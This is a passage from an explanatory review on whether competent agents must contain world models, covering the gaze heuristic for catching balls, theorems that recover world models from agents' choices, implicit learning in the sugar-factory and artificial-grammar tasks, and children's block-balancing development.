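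The physicist Seville Chapman described it in *Catching a Baseball* (1968). Suppose that the ball has horizontal speed v and stays in the air for a time T, and ignore air resistance. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), which is zero at the start and at the end. A fielder who is standing where the ball will land is a horizontal distance v(T − t) away from it. The tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by the distance:

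tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If she is standing anywhere else, the factor doesn't cancel. The table shows the tangent for a ball that travels at 20 metres per second horizontally and lands after four seconds, 80 metres from the bat (with g rounded to 10 metres per second squared).

| Seconds | Height of ball (metres) | Fielder at 70 metres | Fielder at 80 metres | Fielder at 90 metres |
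|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For the fielder at 70 metres, the tangent rises faster and faster, and the ball will pass over her head. For the fielder at 90 metres, the rise slows down, and the ball will drop in front of her. So the rule is to run back if the rise speeds up and forward if it slows down.

A fielder will reach the ball if she runs so that the tangent of its angle of elevation, from where she is, rises at a steady rate c, whatever that rate is. The tangent is the ball's height divided by her horizontal distance from it, so at time t that distance is the height divided by ct. This equals g(T − t)/2c, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the ball's flight time, and it shrinks to zero just as the ball comes down. If she starts 70 metres from the batter and the ball lands at 80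 metres after four seconds, she backs away at a steady 2.5 metres per second and arrives as it lands.

She doesn't have to know v, g or T, and the ball doesn't have to follow the path in the derivation. If the ball comes down to her eye level while the tangent is still well above zero, its distance from her must have reached zero. So the rule still works with air resistance if she can run fast enough, but a fielder who calculated the landing point from EQUATION would run too far out.

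There is good evidence that people do something like this. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent rising at a nearly constant rate. In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) pointed out that people are poor at judging acceleration. They proposed a different gaze rule, in which a fielder runs so that the ball seems to climb in a straight line, and found that fielders' runs fitted it. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) used virtual reality to change the ball's flight in mid-air. The players' runs fitted Chapman's rule better than the straight-line rule or the prediction of a landing point.

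Belousov and colleagues responded by defending prediction in *Catching Heuristics are Optimal Control Policies* (2016). They treated catching as an optimal control problem, using the mathematics of choosing the best sequence of actions under uncertainty, and computed what an ideal catcher with a model of the ball would do. When the catcher has time to keep watching the ball, the best plan looks just like the gaze rules. When reaction time is long compared with the ball's flight, or the catcher sees too poorly to rely on corrections, the best plan is to predict. So a fielder who seems to be following a gaze rule could be planning from a model.

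This weakens the evidence from running paths, but it isn't evidence that fielders have the model. An engineer could solve the control problem once and build the resulting rule into a robot that contains no information about gravity. People might have acquired such a rule through evolution or practice. A better test is what a fielder can do besides catching. Some outfielders turn their backs on a long hit, sprint, and look up again near the end. A rule that needs a continuous view of the ball can't explain this, so they probably also have some way of predicting where the ball will land.

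If a fielder has only the gaze rule, she makes a long series of correct choices without a model of the ball. The rule works because of facts about flight and geometry, but nothing in her represents the ball's path, and she couldn't use the rule to predict where the ball will be a second later. She therefore fails Freeborn's own conditions for understanding the path.

### Good regulators

Several theorems appear to prove that correct choices can't be made without a model. The classical one is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) states as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

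A regulator here is anything that responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome steady. The best regulators minimize the outcome's entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. If a regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state, and those actions lead to different outcomes, this can only add to the entropy, so it could do at least as well by sticking to one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system.

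Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this is a very weak sense of "model", because the fixed rule may assign the same action to every state. For example, a valve rusted shut keeps the flow through a pipe at zero, however the pressure changes. The flow has no entropy, so the valve is a perfect regulator and, by the theorem, a model of the water supply, though nobody could learn anything about the supply from it.

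### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result. They define an agent as anything that takes in a goal and what has happened so far and returns an action. They assume that its environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and a world model is a list of those probabilities that is accurate to within some error.

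The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and either-or combinations of such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. No agent always succeeds, so the theorem compares it with the best possible one. If an agent has failure rate δ, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve for that goal.

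The proof is a procedure for extracting the world model from the agent's choices. For example, a robot faces a door with a button that opens it 70% of the time. An examiner gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can flash a green light, press the button ten times, and succeed if the door opens at most k times. Or it can flash a red light, press the button ten times, and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot's first action, flashing one of the lights, commits it to that option.

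The examiner repeats this for every k from 0 up. The chance of more than six openings in ten is about 65%, so at k = 6 the best choice is red. The chance of more than seven is only 38%, so at k = 7 the best choice is green. A perfect robot therefore switches at seven, and the examiner can estimate from this that the button works seven times in ten, without asking the robot for a probability. The examiner can learn nearly as much from a much worse robot. One that achieves only half the best possible success rate may choose wrongly at six or seven, where red and green have fairly similar chances of success, but it must still choose correctly at five and eight, so it will switch at six, seven or eight.

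By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the examiner recovers the whole world model. If p is a true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten presses of the button count as a goal of depth 21, because each press, each result and the light is a sub-goal. The bound for the button is as follows.

| Presses | Depth of goal | Perfect agent | Half the best success rate | A tenth of the best success rate |
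|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that is bad at very long goals can therefore reveal as much as one that is perfect at shorter ones. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a machine breaks once in every thousand uses, the error can be three times as large as the probability, even with a perfect agent and 100 trials. The agent may therefore not have learned that the machine ever breaks.

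The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal settled by its next action, but has no guaranteed ability beyond that, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. For example, a robot that has one press to open a door needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work. It will choose the left one whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The difference between 90% and 20% matters a great deal over ten presses.

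The fielder who follows a gaze rule is in a similar position. A catch takes several seconds, but she makes it through a series of immediate corrections, and she has only one goal. If she also had to decide, as the ball left the bat, whether to go for the catch or wait for the bounce, she would need some idea of whether she could reach the ball in time.

### Extensions and objections

The theorem's assumptions are strong, and several papers from 2026 relax them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below a half. The limit is needed because an agent that fails half the time could be tossing a coin at every either-or choice, and its choices would then reveal nothing about a model.

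Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The examiner can offer the robot a choice between a run of openings and a run of failures. If the button works 70% of the time, the probability of three openings in a row is 0.34 and the probability of a single failure is 0.30, so a perfect robot chooses the three openings. The probability of four openings in a row is 0.24, so the robot chooses the single failure over those. From these two choices alone, the examiner can infer that the button's reliability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

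The theorem holds even when the agent cannot see which state it is in. Cifuentes explains that after the first action, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until it has made enough attempts, so only the first choice requires thought. The agent may then achieve its goal without ever finding out, because the goals refer to the true states of the world and not to what the agent observes. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would need to know nothing about the world.

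Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires competence on average instead of at every goal, and adds a result about memory. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed door, and a minute ago it either heard the lock click or didn't. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it will make the same bet about the door in both cases and be wrong in one of them. To do well across such cases, it must remember the click. But this holds only for differences that the tasks test. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep track of something that never matters to its goals.

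Nayebi also notes that the recovered model isn't enough to answer some what-if questions. Suppose two buttons each open a door half the time. In one building they work at the same moments, and in another each works only when the other doesn't. The chance that a given button will open the door is the same in both buildings, so the world model is the same too. If a robot presses the left button and the door stays shut, it can't tell from the model whether the right one would have worked.

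Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that if an agent chooses by its current state alone and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal at which the agent fails more often than that. For example, if an agent is 99% as good as the best at one step and has to repeat it 460 times, its chance of success falls below 1% of the best possible. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a depth first. But the bound Richens and colleagues give becomes tight only for deep goals, where real agents are least likely to meet its condition.

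Lu and colleagues conclude that competent agents have accurate models of only some parts of their environment. They test one transition at a time, such as picking up a key, by checking whether the agent is reliable on goals that depend only on that transition. If it is, they can guarantee an error of at most about 0.7 percentage points at depth 100, compared with 5.3 for the earlier bound. In one experiment, they trained an agent on a limited sample of moves in a maze with 625 states. The agent found nearly the shortest route when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often went round in circles when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

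The method only works if the examiner already knows the true probability or has a good estimate of it. The maze agent also planned its routes on an explicit map built from its sample, so the experiment shows where an existing model was accurate, but not that good performance produced a model.

The original theorem's conclusion may hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

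### How much competence is enough?

None of these results shows that an agent uses its world model, as Richens and colleagues make clear. They prove that the model is "encoded in the agent's policy", meaning that someone who knew all the agent's choices could calculate it. The agent itself may be unable to do this calculation, so their claim is weaker than saying that it has an internal model.

A look-up table can satisfy the theorem. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Suppose a programmer stores the right first choice for each probability and each k from 0 to 9, which makes 20,000 entries, and has the agent wander at random after its first action. Cifuentes's argument implies that this agent is perfect at all the goals the proof uses. An examiner could recover the 2,000 probabilities from it to roughly one decimal place. But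 the agent would have no entry for a goal such as going to state 12 and then to state 5, and no way to combine the entries it has.

This changes as the range of goals grows. A sequence of ten sub-goals, each naming one of the 100 pairs of state and action, can take 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ forms, and allowing either-or combinations makes the number far larger. A table of answers soon becomes as impossible as Block's. A list of 2,000 probabilities, with a general method for planning from them, would cover all these goals and take far less of an agent's limited memory.

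At the other extreme, an agent with a single goal needs very little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that maximize one fixed reward. Learning which policy is best gives an observer n log m bits of information about the world, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. Writing down that world's 2,000 transition probabilities to two decimal places takes about 13,000 bits. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore lack nearly all of a world model.

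An agent that is competent at a moderate range of tasks seems to need part of a model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for this case, showing that an agent that plans well with a limited set of actions must encode an accurate model of what those actions do. The fielder could probably manage a second task, such as running to a base, with a second simple rule. If she also had to judge which hits were catchable, where to stand for each batter and how to adjust for wind, she could keep adding rules, but a single model of how balls fly would work for all three. The theorems don't specify when she would have to switch from rules to a model, and they assume nothing about whether she could describe what she had learned.

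## Can people use a model they cannot state?

People can often do something well without being able to explain how. They may base their choices on an inexplicit model, one they cannot describe. The best-known experiments on this question use a simulated sugar factory, which the Oxford psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent described in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984).

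On each turn the player chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, in steps of 100, and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. The goal is to keep output at 9,000 tons. The player never sees the rule:

new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + random step

Output is in thousands of tons and the workforce is in hundreds. The random step is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, so it moves the result by one unit on about two-thirds of turns. Results below 1 become 1, and results above 12 become 12. The game starts with 600 workers and 6,000 tons.

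The minus sign makes the factory hard to control, because a high output on one turn lowers the output on the next. After a turn at 6,000 tons, 900 workers produce 12,000 tons. If the player keeps all 900, they produce 6,000 tons on the next turn. The table shows four turns for each of three players, leaving out the random step.

| Turn | Adds workers when output is low, cuts them when it is high | Always 900 workers | Halfway rule |
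|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 tons | 6,000 tons | 6,000 tons |
| 1 | 800 workers: 10,000 | 12,000 | 800 workers: 10,000 |
| 2 | 700 workers: 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 workers: 10,000 |
| 3 | 900 workers: 12,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 workers: 10,000 |
| 4 | 600 workers: 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 workers: 10,000 |

A player who follows common sense makes the swings in output worse. Dienes and Fahey point out in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system* that the best workforce, in hundreds, is halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the target is 9,000, the best workforce is 700, since 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. After an output of 9,000 tons, it is 900, which keeps output at the target until a random step disturbs it. After 6,000 tons, it would be 750, which the game does not allow, so the player has to aim for 8,000 or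 10,000 tons.

Because of the random step, experimenters count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target, usually without telling the players. A player who always used the halfway rule would be on target on about five turns in six. Choosing at random would put a player on target on about one turn in eight, according to a simulation in Taatgen and Wallach's *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based* (2002).

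### Better control, worse answers

After the game, players answered written questions such as what would happen if output was 6,000 tons and the next workforce was 900. In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that practice improved players' control of the system without improving their answers, while verbal instruction improved only their answers. Thinking aloud had no effect on its own, but people who received instruction and also thought aloud controlled the system better. Instructed players who did not think aloud seemed to have knowledge that they did not use to control the system.

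Players who were better at control also tended to give worse answers. A correlation runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they always rise together. Of Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations between control and answers, nine were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.31. If players had used one model for both tasks, the correlations should have been positive. Hayes and Broadbent later proposed that people learn in two ways. One is selective and effortful, and people can report what they learn. In the other, they passively accumulate knowledge of what goes with what.

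Besides answering multiple-choice questions, players can show what they are able to report by instructing someone else. Stanley and colleagues (1989), whose work Dienes and Fahey describe, asked players after every ten turns to give complete instructions, then had newcomers follow them. The instructions helped the newcomers only when players gave them at least 40 turns after their own performance had improved. This is a good test because it measures whether the instructions are useful. The results suggest that players could eventually explain their skill, but only well after they had acquired it.

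### Asking about places players never went

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation of the negative correlation, which Berry herself had found earlier. With 12 levels of output and 12 workforces, the factory has 144 possible transitions. A good controller stays near the target and sees few of them. She may know what 900 workers do at 9,000 tons but have no idea what 300 do at 4,000, because she has never seen that situation. The questions cover the whole range of transitions, so a bad controller, who sees more of them, can answer more of the questions.

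In the first experiment, 38 students at the University of Bonn played two rounds of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions. The students were on target about eight times in the first round and nine in the second. They got five questions right on average, compared with three at most by guessing. In a second experiment, 81 students played three rounds of 20 turns and answered 24 questions. About half kept one target throughout, and the others had a new target in each round.

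| Group | Transitions seen and control | Transitions seen and right answers | Control and right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, round 1 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| First experiment, round 2 | −0.40 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Second experiment, same target | −0.47 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| Second experiment, changing target | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

Students who had seen more transitions controlled the factory worse but answered more questions correctly, both in the second round of the first experiment and again when the target did not change. In the first experiment, students correctly answered 56% of questions about transitions they had seen in the game and 39% of questions about transitions they had not seen.

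But the correlation between control and answers, which this account was meant to explain, was never reliably below zero. Buchner and colleagues suspected that their first sample mixed different kinds of learner, and used a statistical procedure to split it in two. In a group of ten who had learned either very little or a lot, control and answers rose together, with a correlation of 0.61. Among the other 28, the correlation was −0.73. Some of that contrast arises because the procedure used these same two scores to sort the students. The correlations with the number of transitions are better evidence, because the procedure did not use that number. Among the 28, it correlated −0.67 with control and 0.64 with right answers.

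The group with changing targets did not behave as predicted. They saw more transitions than the others (39.5 against 31.1 on average), yet answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7). Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw so many different transitions that they saw each one too rarely to remember it. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. The same students did relatively well on questions about the largest and smallest workforces. They had apparently noticed that 1,200 workers always push output to the top and 100 always push it to the bottom, a simple rule that worked even for transitions they had never seen.

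With enough experience, a player might discover something equivalent to the whole equation, and would then do well at both controlling the system and answering questions about it. Buchner and colleagues cite Sanderson (1989) on this point. Her paper, *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, reports four experiments on when performance and verbal knowledge go together. Participants solved equations by trial and error without knowing their form. The gap between control and answers may therefore occur in a middle stage of learning, after players have picked up something useful but before they have worked out the rule.

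The reinterpretation does not affect Berry and Broadbent's results on practice and instruction, as Buchner and colleagues acknowledge. But it does show that a questionnaire has to cover the information that players actually use.

A person can do as well as a typical player without paying any attention to what the factory does. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment said that it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who did exactly this on every turn. The simulated players averaged 10.3 hits in 30 turns, slightly more than the real students, because random steps sometimes bring output close to 9,000 tons and 900 workers then tend to keep it nearby for a while. Their scores ranged from 0 to 29 entirely through luck. Berry and Broadbent gave each player a different series of random steps, so luck contributed to those players'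 scores too.

### Remembering what worked

In 1986 Broadbent and two colleagues suggested that players build up a look-up table, finding the past situation most similar to the current output and repeating what worked. Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey tested this. In one experiment, 20 volunteers improved from an average of 8.2 hits in the first round of 40 turns to 13.0 in the second. The experimenters then named levels of output and asked what workforce would reach the target. The volunteers were right for 26% of the levels they had met in the game and 7% of those they had not.

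After 80 turns, players had probably met all but a few levels, so the 7% comes from a small number of questions. But Dienes and Fahey had found the same thing in an earlier experiment, where players did no better than chance in new situations.

The volunteers also said which levels they remembered seeing. They were no more likely to choose a good workforce for a level they recognized than for one they had forgotten. Squire and Frambach found that people with amnesia were not impaired at first on these control tasks. If Dienes and Fahey are right, players have knowledge made up of stored cases that they cannot consciously recall.

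Taatgen and Wallach wrote a program that works this way. It begins with a few rules of thumb, such as adding workers when output is low, and records the starting output, workforce and resulting output of every turn. To choose a workforce, it looks for a record that starts near the current output and ends near the target. Suppose output is 2,000 tons, a starting point the program has not encountered before, and the nearest useful record is "from 1,000 tons, 500 workers gave 8,000". The program hires 500 workers. The equation, which the program does not have, gives an output of 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 thousand tons, which counts as a hit. When Taatgen and Wallach gave the program the first-round turns of each of 40 students, its second-round scores were similar to the students' own, which averaged about ten hits in 40 turns.

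Whether these records amount to a model depends on what they contain. Dienes and Fahey's table pairs a situation with an action and leaves out the result. The program's records also include the result, so the program could search the same records for a way to reach 3,000 tons. A complete and accurate set of these records would be a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, but it would not meet Freeborn's definition of understanding, which rules out memorized lists. Students who had seen 20 or 30 transitions also had only a fraction of the complete set.

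Remembered cases do not explain all the results. In *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, Fum and Stocco (2003) changed the target from 9,000 tons to 3,000 between rounds. Players who made this switch averaged 12.8 hits with the new target, compared with 10.6 for players who had started on it. Practice with the old target seems to have helped, although few of the remembered cases would have been useful. Fum and Stocco's program chooses among simple strategies, such as repeating the last workforce or picking a number close to the target, and uses the successful ones more often. It scored 12.1 after the same change. In *Knowledge representation acquired in a dynamic process control task*, Prattini (2006) also found that tests with a new target and a new scale did not support the idea that players rely only on a look-up table. Which explanation is right remains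 unsettled, but a player could get typical scores with either remembered cases or simple strategies, and neither requires knowing the equation.

### Rules or fragments of letters

The psychologist Arthur Reber began a separate line of research in 1967, in which people memorize strings of letters without knowing that the strings follow rules. The rules are a diagram of paths, where each step adds a letter and only certain steps are possible. The experimenter then reveals that there were rules and asks people to sort new strings into those that fit and those that don't. They typically get 60% to 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The psychologists Redington and Chater note that participants can usually explain little of how they do it. Reber concluded that people had unconsciously learned the abstract rules.

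*Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of such research, lists some strings from one of these artificial grammars, including "xmxrttvtm", "vtvtm" and "xxrvtm". All three end in "vtm". Someone who remembers only that ending has a reason to accept a new string that shares it, and may do better than chance by remembering a few dozen such fragments.

Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau, in *Synthetic grammar learning* (1990), defended the alternative that people sort strings by familiar fragments. They were more concerned with what to measure than how to measure it. If people rely on fragments, their failure to state the rules does not show that their knowledge is unconscious. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, asked people to judge isolated parts of strings. These judgments were enough to account for how well they sorted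 whole strings.

Reber's side can reply that people still do better than chance when experimenters replace all the letters between learning and testing, so that "vtm" no longer appears anywhere. This suggests that they know something about the structure. But a person could notice that "bffb" has the same pattern of repeats as "vttv", which she remembers, so remembering fragments and looking for such matches might be enough to beat chance. Taatgen and Wallach credit Redington and Chater with showing that surprisingly simple programs that store only fragments do very well on these transfer tests.

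*Unconscious knowledge* quotes an experiment in which another of Reber's successors looked at the answers people gave when they said they were literally guessing. Those answers were right 65% of the time. The experiment had only ten participants, but it suggests that they were unaware of knowing anything. It doesn't show whether they knew rules or fragments.

### How good are tests of awareness?

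A person who fails a test of reportable knowledge may have the knowledge but have been unlucky. Suppose someone knows enough to average 60% on yes-or-no tests. On a test with 20 questions, she will score ten or fewer about a quarter of the time. When that happens, a researcher who classifies everyone scoring 50% or less as unaware will include her. Her knowledge still helps her on the main task, so the "unaware" group appears to be using unconscious knowledge. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes this mistake in studies of implicit learning and subliminal perception.

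Noisy tests also hide real correlations. A test's reliability is the extent to which it puts people in the same order when they take it again, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If control and reportable knowledge truly correlate at 0.6, and the reliabilities of their measures are 0.45 and 0.40, the observed correlation will be about 0.25. With 38 students, a researcher could easily miss it. Low reliability cannot make a positive correlation negative, except by chance, but it makes the absence of a positive correlation much weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

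*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* reviews the usual ways of comparing performance with awareness and concludes that such scores generally cannot rule out a single process behind both. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, warn that many awareness tests are too weak to detect existing awareness, so some reported unconscious effects may be conscious. For the sugar factory, Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, judged that the knowledge is accessible to consciousness and that there is little evidence for a strong separation.

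Claims of learning without awareness have held up better for some tasks than for others. When people press keys in response to signals that follow a hidden repeating sequence, they can learn the sequence. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, call this one of the few cases where researchers agree that learning may happen without awareness. Even sceptics accept that such knowledge is hard to put into words. Dienes notes that Shanks, who doesn't believe in unconscious knowledge, tried a standard task and found that explaining what he had learned moments earlier took a "Herculean" effort.

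### Telling a model from a habit

In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John separate two questions that the idea of implicit learning combines, namely whether people are aware of what they learn and whether they learn abstract rules or instances and fragments. The accounts of the sugar factory and letter-string tasks include all four combinations of answers.

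| | Can report it | Cannot report it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases or fragments | Perruchet and Pacteau on letter strings | Dienes and Fahey on the sugar factory |
| Rules | A player who has worked out the equation | Reber on letter strings |

If the test is a good one, a failure to report places someone in the right-hand column but doesn't show which row they belong in. To find that out, an experimenter has to see how far the knowledge extends.

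The evidence so far suggests that knowledge people cannot state often doesn't transfer well to new tasks. Berry and Broadbent found in 1988 that players who had learned one control task did no better on another that used the same equation with a different story, even when told how the tasks were related. Someone with a model of the equation should have passed this test, which resembles Freeborn's check that a prediction stays the same when irrelevant details change.

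The most promising evidence that people can use a rule they cannot state comes from a game in which the player exchanges messages with a computer character called Ellis, on a 12-point scale from "very rude" to "loving". In one version, the player tries to get Ellis to be "polite", and Ellis's reply is two points less friendly than the player's latest message, give or take a random step. Players did well in situations they had not met before, and Dienes and Fahey concluded that they had learned a rule. But a player could also reach the target by sending "friendly" every time, and that habit would work in new situations without any idea of how Ellis works.

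Changing the target would show whether a player relies on a habit or a model. A player who knew that Ellis replies two points lower could aim for "indifferent" straight away by sending "very polite", even if she could not explain why. In the sugar factory, a player who knew the equation without being able to state it could bring output from 5,000 tons to 3,000 by hiring 400 workers on the first turn after the target changed. Fum and Stocco's players carried something over to a new target, but their scores are totals for a whole round, and a player could also raise her total by trying familiar strategies until one worked.

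## What changes when a model becomes explicit?

Players of the sugar-factory game could not explain their skill until some time after they had acquired it. In children, the delay can last for years. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wrote two books about this delay, published in French in 1974 and in English as *The Grasp of Consciousness* and *Success and Understanding*.

In one of Piaget's tasks, a child whirls a ball on a string and lets go so that it lands in a box. If the child is at the centre of a clock face on the floor, the box is beyond the 12. The ball flies off in a straight line in the direction it was moving when released, so a child whirling it clockwise has to let go at about nine o'clock. Children of about five often manage this after some practice. But when Piaget's team asked where they had let go, they said twelve o'clock, right in front of the box, which would have sent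 the ball off to the right. Children generally did not describe the release correctly until they were between about nine and twelve years old.

Children made similar mistakes about crawling. Four-year-olds who had just crawled across the floor said that they moved one hand, then the other, then one foot, then the other. Slightly older children said that they moved the hand and foot on one side, then those on the other. Many were seven or eight before they correctly said that a hand moves together with the opposite foot.

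A child who believes that a thrown object travels straight from the thrower to the target will conclude that she must have let go while the ball was in front of the box. She reports what her theory implies, even though she let go at a different point. Piaget thought that people first become aware of their goal and the result, and only later of the means. In the second book he described understanding as succeeding in thought, and argued that explanation eventually overtakes action, so that by 11 or 12 children can often plan what will work before they try it.

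### Blocks on a narrow bar

In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974), Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked children to balance blocks across a metal bar one centimetre wide. The blocks were 15 or 30 centimetres long and came in seven types.

| Types | Where the weight is | Balances at its middle? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Spread evenly | Yes |
| C and D | In plain view, as a block glued to a strip of plywood | No, though D's thicker plywood makes the glued block matter less |
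| E and F | Hidden, as metal inside one end or small weights in a cavity | No |
| G | So uneven that the block needs a counterweight | No |

A block stays up only if its centre of gravity is over the bar. Suppose a 30-centimetre block of type E consists of 200 grams of wood and a 100-gram piece of metal centred 27 centimetres from the left end. (These weights are invented.) It balances at (200 × 15 + 100 × 27) ÷ 300 = 19 centimetres from that end. A child who puts the middle of the block on the bar is therefore off by 4 centimetres, and the width of the bar allows an error of only half a centimetre either way.

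The experimenters observed 44 children aged four and a half to nine and a half, and 23 of them again about a year later. They also watched five toddlers play with the blocks. The toddlers put a block on the bar at any point, let go and repeated this, and the two youngest soon decided that the aim was to make a loud bang. The three oldest pressed hard with a finger on the part of the block above the bar, as if nailing it in place, but never moved the block to a different point.

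Many children of four to six began by pushing a block and discovered that it had properties of its own. They then tried it lengthwise, widthwise and on end, and many kept exploring after they got it to balance. Four- and five-year-olds could eventually balance the blocks by feel, sliding each one over the bar and catching it when it tipped.

Six- and seven-year-olds did worse on the weighted blocks. They believed that things balance at their middle, and kept putting the middle of each block on the bar. *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) cites a later report by Karmiloff-Smith that these children called the weighted blocks impossible to balance. They still tried the middle when an experimenter left an identical block balanced off-centre in front of them. But with their eyes closed, they went back to working by feel and succeeded.

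Eight- and nine-year-olds succeeded on the weighted blocks again. They also tended to start at the middle, but they moved the block when it tipped and used what they had learned on the next block of the same type. Some explained that a block can be heavier on one side.

Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder gave these ages only as a rough guide. They did not standardize the order of the blocks, because they formed hypotheses about each child as they went along and chose problems to test those hypotheses. Spensley notes that the original paper contains no quantitative results and describes seven sequences of actions, which Karmiloff-Smith reduced to three phases in 1984.

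### What the dip in performance means

The rule that things balance at their middle is a crude model of balancing. It is easy to remember, applies to blocks the child has never seen, and works for rulers, planks and most other things she is likely to pick up. But it leaves out weight, so a child who adopts it will score lower than she did before on a test with many weighted blocks.

The eyes-closed result suggests that the older children still had the younger children's skill but that the rule stopped them from using it. So a model can cause behaviour, as Freeborn and others require, but make that behaviour worse because the model is wrong.

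The rule also gives the child something to correct. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder distinguished two ways a child can interpret the same event. When a weighted block balances off-centre, a child who only wants it to stay up sees a success, but a child who believes that blocks balance at their middle sees a counterexample. If the block falls when she puts its middle on the bar, that also counts against her rule, whereas a child working by feel just moves the block. But children don't always correct the rule when they meet a counterexample. Some keep it by calling the block impossible to balance, and some of these children did so even with the counterexample in front of them.

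Karmiloff-Smith saw a parallel in the way children learn English verbs. They first say "thought", which they have learned as a separate word, then sometimes "thinked", once they notice the regular ending, and finally "thought" again. Children say the same word at the first and last stages, but only at the last stage do they have both a rule and its exceptions.

A dip in scores can also come from the choice of problems. The psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a balance scale with weights on pegs and asked which side would go down. The correct method is to multiply the weight on each side by its distance from the centre. Siegler described children's progress as a series of better and better rules, which Spensley sets out. At first they compare only the weights. Later they consider distance too, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has its weights further out. Here are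 two such problems, each with three possible answers (left, right or balance).

| Left side | Right side | Compares weights | Considers both, then guesses | Multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weights on peg 2 (4 × 2 = 8) | 2 weights on peg 3 (2 × 3 = 6) | Right | Right one time in three | Right |
| 3 weights on peg 2 (3 × 2 = 6) | 2 weights on peg 4 (2 × 4 = 8) | Wrong | Right one time in three | Right |

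A child who discovers that distance matters has learned something true, but gets worse at the first problem and better at the second. An examiner who used only one kind of problem would therefore see either a dip or steady improvement, depending on the kind. The six-year-olds' dip likewise depends on the weighted blocks, and an examiner who used only types A and B would have missed it.

### Levels of redescription

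Karmiloff-Smith built a general theory on results like these. She proposed that children's minds take knowledge that only drives behaviour and recode it into forms the children can inspect and reuse, a process she called representational redescription. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) describes this as a change from information in a system to knowledge available to that system.

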